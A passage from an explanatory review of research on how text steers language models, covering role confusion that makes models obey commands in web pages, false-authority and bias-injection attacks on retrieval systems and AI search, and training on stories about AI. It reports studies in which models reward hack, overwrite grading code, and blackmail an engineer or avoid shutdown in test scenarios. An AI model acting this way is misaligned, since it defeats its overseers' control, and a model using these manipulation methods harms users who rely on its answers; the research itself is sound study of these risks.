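With user tags, the probe gave the same text only a 2% probability of coming from the user. The text's style determined the probe's estimate, and the tag made almost no difference.

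The same thing happened with text written by real users. The researchers took 200 conversations, put tool tags around the users' words and tested four models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters. If the models had relied on the tags, the probes should have read close to 0% "user" and 100% "tool". The average readings were 76% to 88% "user" and at most 20% "tool".

Ye and colleagues conclude that tags and style feed into the same internal signal, and that style contributes more. A likely reason is that the two almost always agree in training data, so a model that relies on style is seldom wrong. Training therefore does little to teach it to follow the tag when they differ. Style is also present throughout a passage, while a tag appears only at its edges.

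Models were more likely to obey a command in a web page when the probe classified the command as the user's words. A probe can detect information in a model's activations that the model doesn't use, but this result is some evidence that models do use it here. The probes covered only four open models, and larger ones may separate the roles better.

### A stated author and an inferred speaker

The evidence doesn't support role confusion as an explanation for the Taiwan result. Germani and Spitale stated the author in their request, and DeepSeek's explanation referred to the author's nationality. The request gave DeepSeek a false author for the statement, but DeepSeek still distinguished the statement from the user's request. In Ye and colleagues' conversation tests, nobody stated an author, and the model inferred the speaker from style. Their web-page tests did include stated speakers, which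 also affected the inference, but those statements concerned the text's role in the conversation, not its author's nationality. Germani and Spitale also measured ratings of an opinion, while the probes measured activations.

Kumar and Chopra tested three open models without changing the prompt. They shifted the activations for the words naming the speaker away from the pattern for a verified source and towards the pattern for a user. This removed 55% to 61% of the difference between the two attributions in how strongly the models favoured the wrong answer. A model's internal representation of the speaker can therefore affect which factual claims it accepts, as well as which commands it obeys. The shifted pattern may reflect authority as well as identity, since a "verified" expert differs from an ordinary user in both.

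If a web page is written in a user's style, a model may treat its text as the user's own words. That makes the model more likely to follow commands in the text, but it might make factual claims less persuasive, at least to a model like GPT-5.4, which gave more weight to a verified source than to a user claiming expertise. No experiment described here tests this.

Ye and colleagues raise another untested possibility. If the boundaries between roles are weak, the enthusiasm of a product page might carry over into the model's own manner and lead it to recommend the product. Role confusion would then directly enable semantic manipulation, since the page would contain no command.

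### When is it sound to trust a source?

*BAIT* (2026), a benchmark of cognitive bias triggers in news, defines authority bias as using a credential in place of evidence. In its example, a "leading nutrition expert" warns that a new formula could be devastating for children. The acceptable version reports that the same expert led a published study of 4,200 people, which found a 12% increase in adverse outcomes.

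This is a good rule for journalists, but too strict for readers. Most people can't check a study of 4,200 people either, and they reasonably rely on sources that are usually right. The important comparison is between how often such a source is right and how often the reader's own judgment is.

GPT-5.4 answered about 92% of the trivia questions correctly without a note. Suppose a source contradicts it, exactly one of them is right, and their errors are independent. If the source is right 95% of the time, then:

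P(source is right | they disagree) = (0.95 × 0.08) / (0.95 × 0.08 + 0.05 × 0.92) ≈ 62%

The model should change its answer. If the source is right only 70% of the time, the same calculation gives about a 17% chance that the source is right in this case, and the model should keep its answer. Where it can, the model should also use its confidence in the particular answer, since 92% is only its average accuracy.

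Some of the flips that Kumar and Chopra measured may therefore be reasonable deference. They made the notes wrong on purpose, but the models had no way to detect that. The same deference helps when a model's information is out of date. Kumar and Chopra say that a proper test should measure the use of correct evidence as well as resistance to false claims.

The word "verified" is the weak point because anyone can type it on a web page. A source that is right 95% of the time is reliable because of its records and checks, and a stranger doesn't gain those by using the same word. Like a vendor's praise of its own program, the claim should hardly change the reader's mind. A false identity works when the model treats the text as if it came from the real source, so it is most effective against a model that has learned correctly which sources are reliable.

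Schuster and colleagues argue that no fixed ranking of sources suits every context, because private interests can capture institutions and a marginalised person may know more about their own situation than an official does. They cite a 1951 study in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*. A model that always preferred newspapers to individuals would wrongly favour *Pravda*.

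A false identity can also discredit a text. Someone who wanted DeepSeek to reject an argument for press freedom could attribute it to "a person from China" instead of rebutting it. Doing so lowered DeepSeek's rating of one such argument from 95% to 20%.

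## Can accurate but one-sided documents tilt an answer?

Accurate documents can tilt a model's answer when most of them argue for the same side. The evidence for this effect is good on disputed questions, where the answer depends on weighing arguments, and weaker on claims that a model can check. A one-sided set of documents can mislead even if every sentence in it is true, whereas a false author name or empty praise such as "world-class" is a flaw in a single text.

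### How true passages can mislead

Suppose a town is deciding whether to close its main street to cars. There are five good arguments for closing it, such as cleaner air, and five against, such as harder deliveries. A councillor asks a model with retrieval whether the town should close the street, and the retrieval software gives the model five passages, each accurately making one of these arguments.

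If the software picks five of the ten arguments at random, there are 252 possible sets. In 200 of them, or 79%, the split is three to two. Only two sets, or 0.8%, come entirely from one side.

In this example, every argument has the same made-up strength. Each argument for closing the street multiplies the odds that closing it is right by 1.5, and each argument against divides them by 1.5. The table shows where a reader who starts at even odds ends up.

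| Arguments the reader sees | Odds in favour | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All ten | 1 | 50% |
| Three in favour, two against | 1.5 | 60% |
| Five in favour | 7.6 | 88% |

The reader who reaches 88% has accepted no false statements, but has wrongly treated the five passages as a fair sample of the debate. A campaigner could find five good arguments for closing the street whether or not closing it was right, so a reader who knew a campaigner had picked the passages should stay at 50%.

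A model seldom has information about how its passages were picked. If five passages agree, somebody may have selected them for their agreement, or informed people may mostly agree, and the text can look the same in both cases.

### Adding slanted passages to a model's sources

Wu and Saxena (2025), in *Bias Injection Attacks on RAG Databases and Sanitization Defenses*, studied deliberate attempts to exploit this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems. A later version of the paper calls the technique epistemic bias injection. The attacker can publish new passages where the system will find them, such as on a blog, but can't change the model, the search software or the existing documents. The passages are meant to be relevant to the question, lean consistently to one side, and contain no false statements or commands.

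To score the slant of a text, the researchers use embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. For each question, they take passages with contrasting views and find the direction in which the embeddings differ most. A text's score is its position along that direction. The effect of the added passages on an answer is then:

slant = score(answer with added passages) − score(answer without them)

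This avoids having to decide what a neutral answer would be. But if a collection already leans one way, that lean becomes the starting point, so the measure detects only changes in bias. The scores also have no everyday unit, and a given shift doesn't show how many answers went from "yes" to "no".

The main test used WIKI-BALANCE, a set of 452 disputed questions with 4,662 real Wikipedia pages about them. Wu and Saxena added one, five or ten passages supporting one side of each question, then repeated the test with the other side. The software retrieved five passages per question, and the prompt included an instruction to think critically about them.

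The answers shifted towards the added passages, and shifted further as more were added. GPT-4.1, a larger commercial model, shifted about as much as Llama-3-8B and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. The software had only five places for retrieved passages, so each added passage it retrieved kept another one out. Depending on how many passages the researchers added, the system lost between 15% and 98% of the relevant Wikipedia pages it would otherwise have found. The effect was weaker on two other sets of questions, which were narrower and left less room for accurate disagreement.

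Wu and Saxena also tested existing defences. An automated fact-checker supported 73% to 79% of the checkable sentences in the added passages, compared with 63% in the genuine ones, so it would have missed the attack and favoured the attacker's material. These results are only weak evidence that the added passages were accurate, because a checker that rejects 37% of the checkable sentences in genuine pages is unreliable.

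Three methods that reorder search results did better. With five or ten added passages, they cut the number of those passages that reached the model to roughly a fifth of what it was without a defence. The two that select for variety also lost 42% to 65% of the relevant genuine pages, a large loss for a system people use to find information.

### A test with human-checked documents

*Factual Yet One-Sided* (Yang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger evidence that accurate but one-sided documents can tilt an answer. The researchers used 210 questions on 42 disputed topics and had a model write one-sided documents for each topic. Two people checked 252 of the 588 documents. After reviewing the doubtful cases, the researchers judged that all 252 made verifiable claims, were supported by the supplied sources, and clearly took one side.

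Claude Opus 4.8 answered each question using five retrieved documents, and another model classified the answers as for, against or neutral. The table shows the percentage of answers in favour minus the percentage against.

| Documents added per topic | Share of the topic's debate documents | Added documents in favour | Added documents against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.4% | +11.5 points | −12.9 points |
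| 4 | 11.9% | +23.0 points | −19.7 points |
| 5 | 14.4% | +29.7 points | −23.4 points |
| 7 | 18.9% | +37.3 points | −32.5 points |

In a separate run without added documents, the balance was +4.3 points. That is within the 95% interval for two documents in favour (1.4 to 21.5), so the smallest addition may have had little effect in that direction, though the larger ones clearly had an effect.

Seven documents made up about 19% of the debate documents on a topic but 28% to 35% of what the model read. The search software evidently ranked them above many of the older ones, possibly because a model wrote them. Wu and Saxena cite earlier work in which retrieval software tended to favour model-written text.

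Four other models also moved towards the added documents at the highest level. The balance ranged from +31.8 points for Gemma-4-31B to +49.5 for Llama 4 Maverick with documents in favour, and from −9.5 for Gemma to −42.4 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro with documents against.

The mix of documents seems to matter as well as the number of planted ones. When the added documents argued against, a method that selected for variety, which can still pick documents that all argue for the same side, let through 0.90 of them per question and left a balance of −14.8 points. Choosing two documents from each side and a neutral one let through slightly more, 0.99, but left a balance of only +3.8. When the added documents argued in favour, the two methods didn't clearly differ.

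The experiment's main weakness is that its prompt instructed the models to answer using only the retrieved documents. Many companies give their systems similar instructions, but if a model could also draw on its training, its answers might shift less.

### When one-sided arguments fail to persuade

A smaller experiment skips the search step and puts the arguments straight into the prompt. For *Can One-sided Arguments Lead to Response Change in Large Language Models?*, Cisneros-Velarde (2026) wrote 30 disputed questions about history, politics and religion, with three to seven plain arguments for one side of each, and checked the arguments by hand for false information. Each model answered every question 50 times, and the majority answer counted as its opinion. The table shows the results for direct yes-or-no questions, with the arguments in a single paragraph.

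| Model | Agreed without arguments | Agreed with arguments |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5 of 30 | 12 of 30 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 7 of 30 | 13 of 30 |
| Mistral 7B | 0 of 30 | 3 of 30 |

Agreement rose in all five models, but four still didn't agree with the view on most questions. Majority voting makes the size of the change hard to judge. A model that goes from agreeing in 24 of 50 runs to 26 counts as persuaded, while one that goes from 2 to 24 doesn't. The form of the question also mattered. When the question stated the view and asked for a yes or no to confirm it, the models stayed neutral in almost every case.

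Arguments borrowed from a different question were less effective, which suggests that the models responded to the arguments' content, not just to a user who seemed to hold an opinion.

In Cisneros-Velarde's test, more arguments didn't reliably persuade more, whereas in the experiment by Yang and colleagues the tilt grew with every added document. The results are compatible because Yang and colleagues' added documents competed with opposing ones for five places, so adding more could leave no room for the other side. In Cisneros-Velarde's test, the other side was absent from the start. The number of arguments also varied by question, so differences between topics could hide a trend.

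Models seem harder to tilt when a claim can be checked. *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) tested a fact-checking system on 500 claims, slanting the text it used to search for evidence. About half of the documents retrieved in one slanted condition were unique to it, yet the number of claims the system judged "supported" changed only modestly. Slanted documents may still contain the fact that settles a claim, but no single fact can settle a question such as whether to close a street.

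### Slanted sources that are also unreliable

Research on slanted sources often includes documents that are inaccurate as well as one-sided. *Uncovering Ideological Bias in RAG with Lexical Multidimensional Analysis* (Salari, Delfino and colleagues, 2026) used 1,117 academic articles about COVID-19, some of which promoted treatments that health regulators had not approved, such as hydroxychloroquine. The researchers sorted the articles by vocabulary patterns into several "discourses", including one that endorses disputed drugs and another that stresses research ethics.

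Four older models, including GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, answered 36 questions with and without articles from the relevant discourse. The researchers measured how similar the answers were in meaning to that discourse, on a scale where 1 is the closest match. With the articles, average similarity rose for five of the six discourses, including from 0.80 to 0.87 for the disputed treatments. It stayed at 0.78 for research ethics.

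These results show that the answers followed the articles' language, but not that the answers agreed with the articles' conclusions. An answer that described the case for hydroxychloroquine in order to reject it would also resemble the articles. The prompt told the models to use only the retrieved text, which would itself raise the similarity. The paper's text and its table of significance tests also differ on which increases are significant.

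In the paper's most striking example, Gemini first rejects hydroxychloroquine with azithromycin because clinical trials found no benefit. A second prompt then describes a discourse and tells Gemini to reflect it, and Gemini says the combination can be effective. Neither answer used retrieved articles, so the reversal is evidence that instructions can change an answer, not that sources can.

In *Bias Amplification in RAG*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) wrote documents designed to reinforce stereotypes and manipulated the search step so that the system would find them. They asked, for example, who performs well in maths, without providing any information that could settle the question. The table shows how often four models gave the stereotyped answer to positively worded questions about gender.

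| Model | Without planted documents | With planted documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 33% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 13% | 60% |
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 5% | 53% |
| Llama-3-8B | 13% | 80% |

The percentages are rough, since most are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests only about 15 questions per condition. In DeepSeek-R1, Qwen and Llama, stereotyped answers rose by 45 to 70 percentage points for age but only 15 to 25 for race. Developers' efforts to remove social bias from a model evidently don't protect it from a biased source. But we can't tell from this experiment what accurate documents would do, and real search software wouldn't retrieve the planted ones so dependably.

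### Tests on live AI search

Several published tests show that a new web page can change what commercial AI search products say, but most of these tests used false information. In *I hacked ChatGPT and Google's AI* (2026), the BBC journalist Thomas Germain describes posting an article on his own website ranking himself first among hot-dog-eating technology reporters, based on a championship that doesn't exist. Within a day, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini app and its AI Overviews repeated the claim. Anthropic's Claude did not repeat it, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

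The software company Ahrefs invented a maker of luxury paperweights and published conflicting stories about it. PPC Land's *What Ahrefs fake brand experiment actually proved about AI search* reports that the company then asked eight AI products 56 questions. Almost all the products used made-up details from other websites, although the brand's own page denied them. Because the brand didn't exist, its own page was no truer than the others, so the test can't show that the products favored false information over true information.

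Success was also unusually easy in both tests, because hardly anyone else had written about the subject. A page about a real political dispute competes with thousands of others, and the search software may never retrieve it. A new page may not be available at first. In *Confirmed*, Solis describes publishing a page that ChatGPT couldn't find soon afterwards, even with web search turned on. Solis concluded that ChatGPT relies on the short extracts in Google's search results. If so, the slant of an extract could matter more than the balance of the full page.

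Self-written rankings are closer to accurate but one-sided material. A company that puts itself at the top of its own list of the best firms in its field is giving a biased opinion, but the list may contain no false facts. Search Engine Land's *What 4 AI search experiments reveal about attribution and buying decisions* says that AI systems pick up such lists and struggle to distinguish them from independent rankings. The article describes patterns seen in ChatGPT, Perplexity, Gemini and AI Overviews, and doesn't claim to have measured the effect precisely. A stronger test would compare the products' answers to a disputed question before and after someone posts accurate but one-sided pages, using similar questions for which nobody posted anything as controls.

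### Should a model simply reflect its sources?

One could reasonably object that a model with retrieval is meant to follow its sources. Developers add retrieval so that answers rest on documents users can inspect. If the documents lean one way, a faithful summary will too, and correcting the lean would add an opinion the documents don't contain.

A one-sided answer is right if the user asks about one-sided documents, as when a councillor wants to know what five particular pages say about closing the street. But if the councillor asks whether the town should close the street, the pages are only some of the evidence. A faithful summary passes on bias when the documents don't represent the available evidence and the answer doesn't tell the reader so. "The five pages I found all support closing it" is honest even if a campaigner wrote all five, but "Closing it would benefit the town" is not a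 fair answer from the same pages.

Standard tests of these systems can miss one-sidedness. Yang and colleagues point out that faithfulness, a common metric, measures whether an answer is consistent with the retrieved text, so an answer that accurately repeats one side can score well. They prompted models to answer a disputed question directly, using only the retrieved documents. A model given five documents from one side couldn't follow that instruction and also present the other side's case, so the fault there lies with the whole system, including the search step and the instruction.

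A set of documents can represent the evidence without giving both sides equal space. If 95 of 100 sound studies find that a drug doesn't work, five studies picked at random will all agree about 77% of the time, and adding two dissenting studies for balance would mislead the reader. In the street example, a random set would be unanimous less than 1% of the time. To judge whether unanimous passages are suspicious, a model needs some idea of how divided the wider debate is. It might have learned that in training, but an instruction to use only the retrieved documents rules out using that knowledge.

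## Can stories about a model change how that model behaves?

Stories about a model can change how it behaves, but the change is often narrow or temporary. A story found in a web search can change a single answer. Documents in training data can change a model's choices across thousands of questions, though later training often weakens the effect. These texts describe the model itself, or AI systems like it, whereas the one-sided passages about closing a street described the subject of the user's question.

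### How the loop works

Persona hyperstition is a feedback loop in which descriptions of a model shape its answers, and those answers add to the descriptions. Suppose users nickname a shopping assistant "the penny-pincher", and posts about the nickname lead it to recommend the cheapest product more often. Users then quote those recommendations online as proof that the nickname fits. The loop is complete only if these new posts strengthen the assistant's habit further. Otherwise, the nickname is an ordinary cue, like praise on a product page.

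Franklin and colleagues trace the idea partly to the philosopher Ian Hacking, who wrote about the "looping effect of human kinds". When experts introduce a label such as a psychiatric diagnosis, the people who receive it may see themselves differently and change how they act. Those changes alter what the label describes, so experts have to revise what they know about it.

The comparison with people is imperfect because a person can respond to a diagnosis for years, while a chatbot that finds a nickname in its search results has it only while those results are in its context, unless the system also stores memories. Training has a more lasting effect, but usually on a later version, so the model that changes may not be the one people were describing.

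In *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models*, Shanahan and Singler (2024) connect hyperstition to AI, arguing that the stories about AI in a model's training data determine which characters it can play. People could therefore publish stories about benevolent AI in the hope that developers will collect them for future training. Shanahan and Singler also note that some active members of the online community they studied share AI-generated text written in a much less benevolent persona.

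In a conversation that was already about hyperstition, a user prompted Claude to elaborate, and Claude speculated that it might become "a digital bodhisattva" and guide humanity towards enlightenment. A model prompted this way will probably produce a self-fulfilling story about AI whether or not such stories have shaped it, so the transcript illustrates the idea without testing it.

### Grok's surname

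The best-known case of a model picking up a story about itself from a search involves Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. This case is easy to confuse with an earlier Grok incident.

PolitiFact reports that on 8 July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic comments and praised Hitler on the social network X. It also called itself "MechaHitler". According to PinkNews' *Musk's AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts after Grok rebrands itself* (2025), this happened a day before xAI planned to release a new model, Grok 4. xAI blamed the posts on outdated instructions that should no longer have been in use. By that account, the posts resulted from commands rather than a story about Grok, so they are not an example of persona hyperstition.

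A few days later, on 13 July, an X user showed Grok 4 Heavy, the $300-a-month version, giving its surname as "Hitler", according to Tech Edition's *Grok chatbot now barred from referencing Elon Musk or calling itself Hitler* (2025). The software developer Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 has no surname, so it searched the internet when asked for one and found a viral meme in which it had called itself "MechaHitler".

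If xAI's account is right, the case shows that a model can take a name from search results and give it as a fact about itself. The question made this unusually easy because, as with the journalist's invented hot-dog championship, there was no true answer online for the model to find instead.

The case doesn't show a lasting change of character. A model can repeat a surname from a web page without adopting the views of the person who had it. To detect such a change, a tester would need to ask Grok 4 about unrelated subjects with web search turned off, and compare its answers with those of a copy never exposed to the meme. xAI says it fixed the problem by adjusting the prompts. That is consistent with the search results being the cause, but doesn't prove it, because a prompt can also suppress a habit the model learned in training.

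The explanation also comes from the company responsible, and a single screenshot doesn't show how often the behavior occurs. A paired test would involve asking for the surname many times with the meme in the search results and many times with it removed.

xAI described a second problem that involves a model's identity without any meme. When a user asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", it reasoned that an AI has no opinions. But it also knew that xAI had made it, so it searched for what xAI or Musk had said on the topic and tried to match that. This resembles DeepSeek's treatment of the Taiwan statement, in which it seemed to infer an author's proper opinion from the author's country. Grok 4 appears to have made a similar inference about itself from the name of its maker.

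### Training a model on descriptions of chatbots

Training can have a deeper effect than a search because it changes the model's parameters. Developers first pretrain a model to predict a huge amount of text, much of it from the web. They then post-train it with examples and rewards to behave as an assistant. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller set of text, and researchers use it to test how a particular kind of document affects a model.

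An early experiment showed that a model can learn a behaviour from a description of it. In *Taken out of context*, Berglund and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on descriptions of seven fictitious chatbots, such as Pangolin, which answers every question in German. They paraphrased each description in 300 ways. The test prompts contained no instructions about the task, so a model could behave like Pangolin only by remembering the description and acting on it. Larger models did this more accurately.

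Nothing else a model has learned competes with a description of an invented chatbot. Anthropic researchers ran a harder test with descriptions of their own model, Claude. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues studied reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score by violating the intent of a request. For example, a model asked for a persuasive phone review might play down the phone's known faults.

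The researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write two sets of documents, one saying that Claude often reward hacks and the other that it never does. Both sets use words related to reward hacking about equally often, and neither contains a demonstration of it, so comparing them separates the effect of the claims about Claude from the effect of exposure to the topic. The table shows how often two of the more capable models reward hacked on a set of office-style tasks.

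| Model | No added documents | Claude often reward hacks | Claude never reward hacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| XL (internal research model) | 4.7% | 9.1% | 3.5% |
| Haiku | 4.1% | 7.2% | 2.9% |

The unfavourable documents roughly doubled the rate in both models, raising it by 4.4 and 3.1 percentage points, and the favourable documents lowered it by just over 1 point. Two other models didn't fit the pattern. Unfavourable documents did not raise the rate in the L model, and favourable ones did not lower it in the S model, which often gave incoherent answers anyway.

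As a side effect, the favourable documents made the XL model more likely to reason about how to get a high reward, which it did in 2.2% of responses, up from 0.5%. Some of these documents explained that following the user's intent is the best way to maximise reward, so the model evidently learned to reason about reward along with the lesson about honesty. A story written to discourage a behaviour may likewise make a model reason about that behaviour more often.

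Hu and colleagues ask readers to treat the work as preliminary. They trained on 92 million tokens in the favourable set and 150 million in the other, and went through each set three times. No nickname or meme would make up so much of a real model's training.

### Stories about AI in pretraining data

A larger experiment tested whether ordinary discussion of AI affects a model. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on data that differed only in what it contained about AI.

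The researchers trained one model on unfiltered web text. For another, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most discussion of AI, including fiction about evil machines. For the other two, they added documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. In one set, the systems chose the misaligned action, such as deceiving their developers or avoiding a shutdown, and in the other they chose the aligned one. The added documents made up about 1% of the training text.

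The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and asked it 4,174 questions. Each question described a situation and offered one aligned and one misaligned action. The added documents covered situations like those in 2,671 of the questions, but not the other 1,503. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before any post-training.

| Training text | Questions with matching documents | Other questions |
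|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Misaligned AI documents added | 51% | 40% |
| Aligned AI documents added | 9% | 6% |

The aligned documents had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to questions they didn't cover. The misaligned documents added only 6 points on the questions they covered and nothing on the others.

Tice and colleagues call this evidence of both self-fulfilling alignment and self-fulfilling misalignment, but the evidence for misalignment is weaker. A model choosing at random would pick the misaligned action 50% of the time, because each question had two options and the researchers used both orders. The unfiltered model's 45% and the 51% after the misaligned documents are both close to that, so these small models may have had no clear preference on many of the questions. Guessing can't explain the 9%, which is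 too far from 50%.

The filtering result comes closest to testing naturally occurring stories, because the filter removed text that people had published. The drop from 45% to 31% suggests that such text affects behaviour. But the filter flagged about 9% of the pretraining data, including neutral writing about AI, so we can't tell how much of the drop came from removing stories about bad behaviour. Filtering may also have left the model with too little information about AI to work out why the misaligned option was attractive.

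These experiments are also a poor guide to what an outsider could do. The 5.5 billion added tokens equal about 41,000 long novels, at roughly three-quarters of a word per token. The researchers generated that much text with other language models, so writing it is no longer a serious obstacle, but an outsider would still have to get it into a developer's training data. In another test, a tenth as much text had a large effect when the researchers added it near the end of training, but an outsider can't choose when a developer uses a web page.

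### Do the effects survive later training?

Almost everyone uses post-trained models, so an effect on a pretrained model matters in practice only if some of it remains after post-training. The evidence on whether it does is mixed.

In the experiment by Tice and colleagues, the benefit of training on aligned documents lasted through post-training. After identical post-training and with a prompt to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on aligned documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unfiltered model. The harm from misaligned documents didn't last in the main experiment, where the model trained on them behaved better after post-training than the unfiltered one. The researchers suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for post-training to target. Other ways of adding the documents did produce lasting increases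 in misalignment.

Hu and colleagues found that realistic post-training removed most of the harm. Before post-training, the Haiku model trained on unfavourable documents tried to overwrite the code that graded its programming answers in 0.09% of cases, compared with 0.02% for the ordinary model. Every realistic form of post-training brought this rate to zero or close to it. Some smaller effects remained, such as slightly more reward hacking on the office-style tasks.

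Documents can also have a lasting influence that isn't visible at first. In another test, Hu and colleagues trained models until they seldom reasoned about reward, then trained them in a setting that rewarded cheating. All of them began to cheat more. Those trained earlier on the unfavourable documents reasoned about reward substantially more than the others, although the documents had seemed to have little effect before the new training.

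OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, a post from March 2026, describes a test of the same kind of documents on a larger and more capable model. Midtraining is an extra stage between pretraining and post-training. The researchers took a model about the size of o4-mini and trained one copy on 340 million tokens of documents about aligned AI, another on the same amount about misaligned AI, and a third on neither. They then trained all three copies in mathematics, coding and other reasoning, but gave them no safety training.

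On the multiple-choice questions from Tice and colleagues, the three copies ranked in the expected order, with smaller gaps than in the original experiment. The order did not hold on tests that looked less like the documents. In most of the chat tests, the copy that had learned from aligned documents scored about the same as the one that had learned from misaligned documents. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, the average scores of all three did not differ significantly.

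The chat results don't fit well with the idea that a model adopts the character in its stories. On every chat test, both copies with added documents scored at least as well as the copy without them. On one benchmark, the copy trained on stories about misaligned AI did better than the copy trained on stories about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that the documents may simply have made alignment more prominent to the model. If so, a text in which an AI deceives its developers could improve behaviour by teaching the model to recognise deception. However, in a test where a model could blackmail someone, the aligned documents led to better behaviour.

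### Can favourable descriptions improve behaviour?

Anthropic reports more encouraging results from documents written to improve Claude. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied a fictional scenario in which an AI agent can avoid being shut down by blackmailing an engineer. They suspected that the model treated the scenario as the start of a dramatic story and continued it as an AI in science fiction might.

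One of their tests used a similar scenario, about sabotaging cancer research, and changed only the AI's name. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved significantly more often under names other than Claude, though the rate was still high under its own. The other names were chosen at random, so they carried no particular reputation. This suggests that safety training had linked good behaviour partly to the character called Claude, and that the model relied more on its general expectations of AI when playing another character.

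The researchers then tried to change those expectations. They trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's written account of the values it wants Claude to have, and on fictional stories about AI systems that act well. Many of the stories showed difficult but ordinary conversations with users, and none were about blackmail. Training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In some comparisons, adding about 12,000 stories to the other documents cut misbehaviour by a factor of 1.3 to 3.

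These improvements are large, but the comparison doesn't show that the favourable content caused all of them. In at least one of the story experiments, the comparison model was trained without the extra documents. A better comparison would use the same number of stories about AI systems that behave badly, or stories with no AI in them. This control matters because unfavourable documents sometimes helped too in the OpenAI experiments. Kutasov and colleagues say they are unsure which features of the stories matter.

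The improvement survived reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. This doesn't contradict the OpenAI result, because the two teams used different rewards and documents. Kutasov and colleagues rewarded harmless behaviour, which pushed the model in the same direction as the documents. OpenAI rewarded reasoning and coding, which did not reinforce what the model had learned about character. Anthropic's documents explained the values of a named model in detail, while those OpenAI used were mostly about invented AI systems.

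Favourable descriptions seem to work best together with examples. In research by Anthropic, training first on documents about a model's specification (its developer's rules for how it should behave) and then on examples reduced misbehaviour more than training on the examples alone. This held for every number of examples tested, from 1,250 to 80,000.

### When examples contradict the description

A description of a model has less influence when the model's later training contradicts it. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) showed this in an invented world where AI clerks assign crews to trading ships. A clerk can follow the Charter, a set of rules that ignores price, or choose the cheapest crew.

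The researchers trained one copy of a model with about 110 billion parameters on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the Charter, and another copy on documents about clerks who maximise profit. Both copies then learned the job from 8,192 examples in which the Charter and the lowest price led to the same choice, so the examples couldn't show either copy which motive to follow.

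The examples didn't show which motive should take priority. When the two motives later conflicted, each copy mostly followed its documents. The first chose the Charter's crew 90% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the opposite motive. These few examples outweighed a very large number of descriptions. The first copy now chose the Charter's crew only 13% of the time, and the second chose the cheapest crew 46% of the time.

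In conversation, the first copy still endorsed the Charter about as often as before and stated a preference for following rules, but it usually chose the cheapest crew. A model's account of its own character is therefore poor evidence of how it will act. Kutasov and colleagues found a related gap in a model that answered "What does Claude think?" and "What do you think?" differently, even after they trained it on documents about Claude.

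Baines and colleagues also tested whether documents can teach a rule that the examples never show. The examples covered five of the Charter's seven clauses, and only the documents covered the other two. The model followed those two 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained on unrelated documents. A smaller model improved only from 26% to 37%. The improvement shrank when the researchers removed worked examples of the two clauses from the documents and left only general descriptions. This matters for stories about real models because a nickname is a general description with no worked examples.

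These results come mostly from one invented task, with a single training run for most conditions. But they fit the wider pattern that descriptions of a model affect its behaviour most when the rest of its training hasn't settled what it should do, such as when Grok is asked for its surname or an agent faces an unfamiliar dilemma.

### Claude's "spiritual bliss" conversations

Franklin and colleagues give Claude as another possible example of persona hyperstition. In 2025 Anthropic documented a tendency for conversations between copies of Claude to turn mystical, which it called a "spiritual bliss attractor". Franklin and colleagues attribute the pattern to Claude's character training combined with the effect of models replying to each other, and say online communities may have reinforced it when they later took up the mystical persona.

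The first part of this account doesn't need a public story about Claude. When two copies of the model talk, each reply becomes part of the other's context, so a slight tendency can grow through a feedback loop within one conversation. If each reply were 10% more spiritual than the last, on some suitable scale, the thirtieth would be about 17 times as spiritual as the starting point (1.1^30).

The timing doesn't settle the matter either. Publicity about the 2025 transcripts can't have caused the conversations in them, but Shanahan and Singler had already published Claude's mystical "digital bodhisattva" conversation in 2024. Text like this could have entered the training data of later models.

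A developer could directly test Franklin and colleagues' suggestion about reinforcement by training two copies of a model, one with the transcripts and the commentary about them and one without. The developer would then count how often each copy drifts into mystical conversation when talking to another instance of itself. Until someone does this, the case is better evidence that models can amplify each other's tendencies than that a model's reputation can change its behavior.

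### Has anyone shown the whole loop?

None of these studies shows the whole loop. The experiments are good evidence that descriptions in training data can change a model's behaviour, at least when there are very many of them. The Grok case is plausible evidence that a description can also do this when the model finds it through search. The evidence is weakest that the model's changed answers go on to affect its later behaviour.

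The closest experiment is in *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026). Emergent misalignment occurs when narrow training, such as on unpopular aesthetic preferences, makes a model misbehave much more widely. The researchers collected the answers that an emergently misaligned version of GPT-4.1 gave to questions about itself, then trained the original GPT-4.1 on them.

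The original model became misaligned too, at a slightly higher rate than the model that had written the self-reports. Self-reports from an ordinary GPT-4.1 had no similar effect. The new misalignment appeared more in what the model did as an agent than in what it said. Training on one model's statements about itself can therefore change another model's behaviour.

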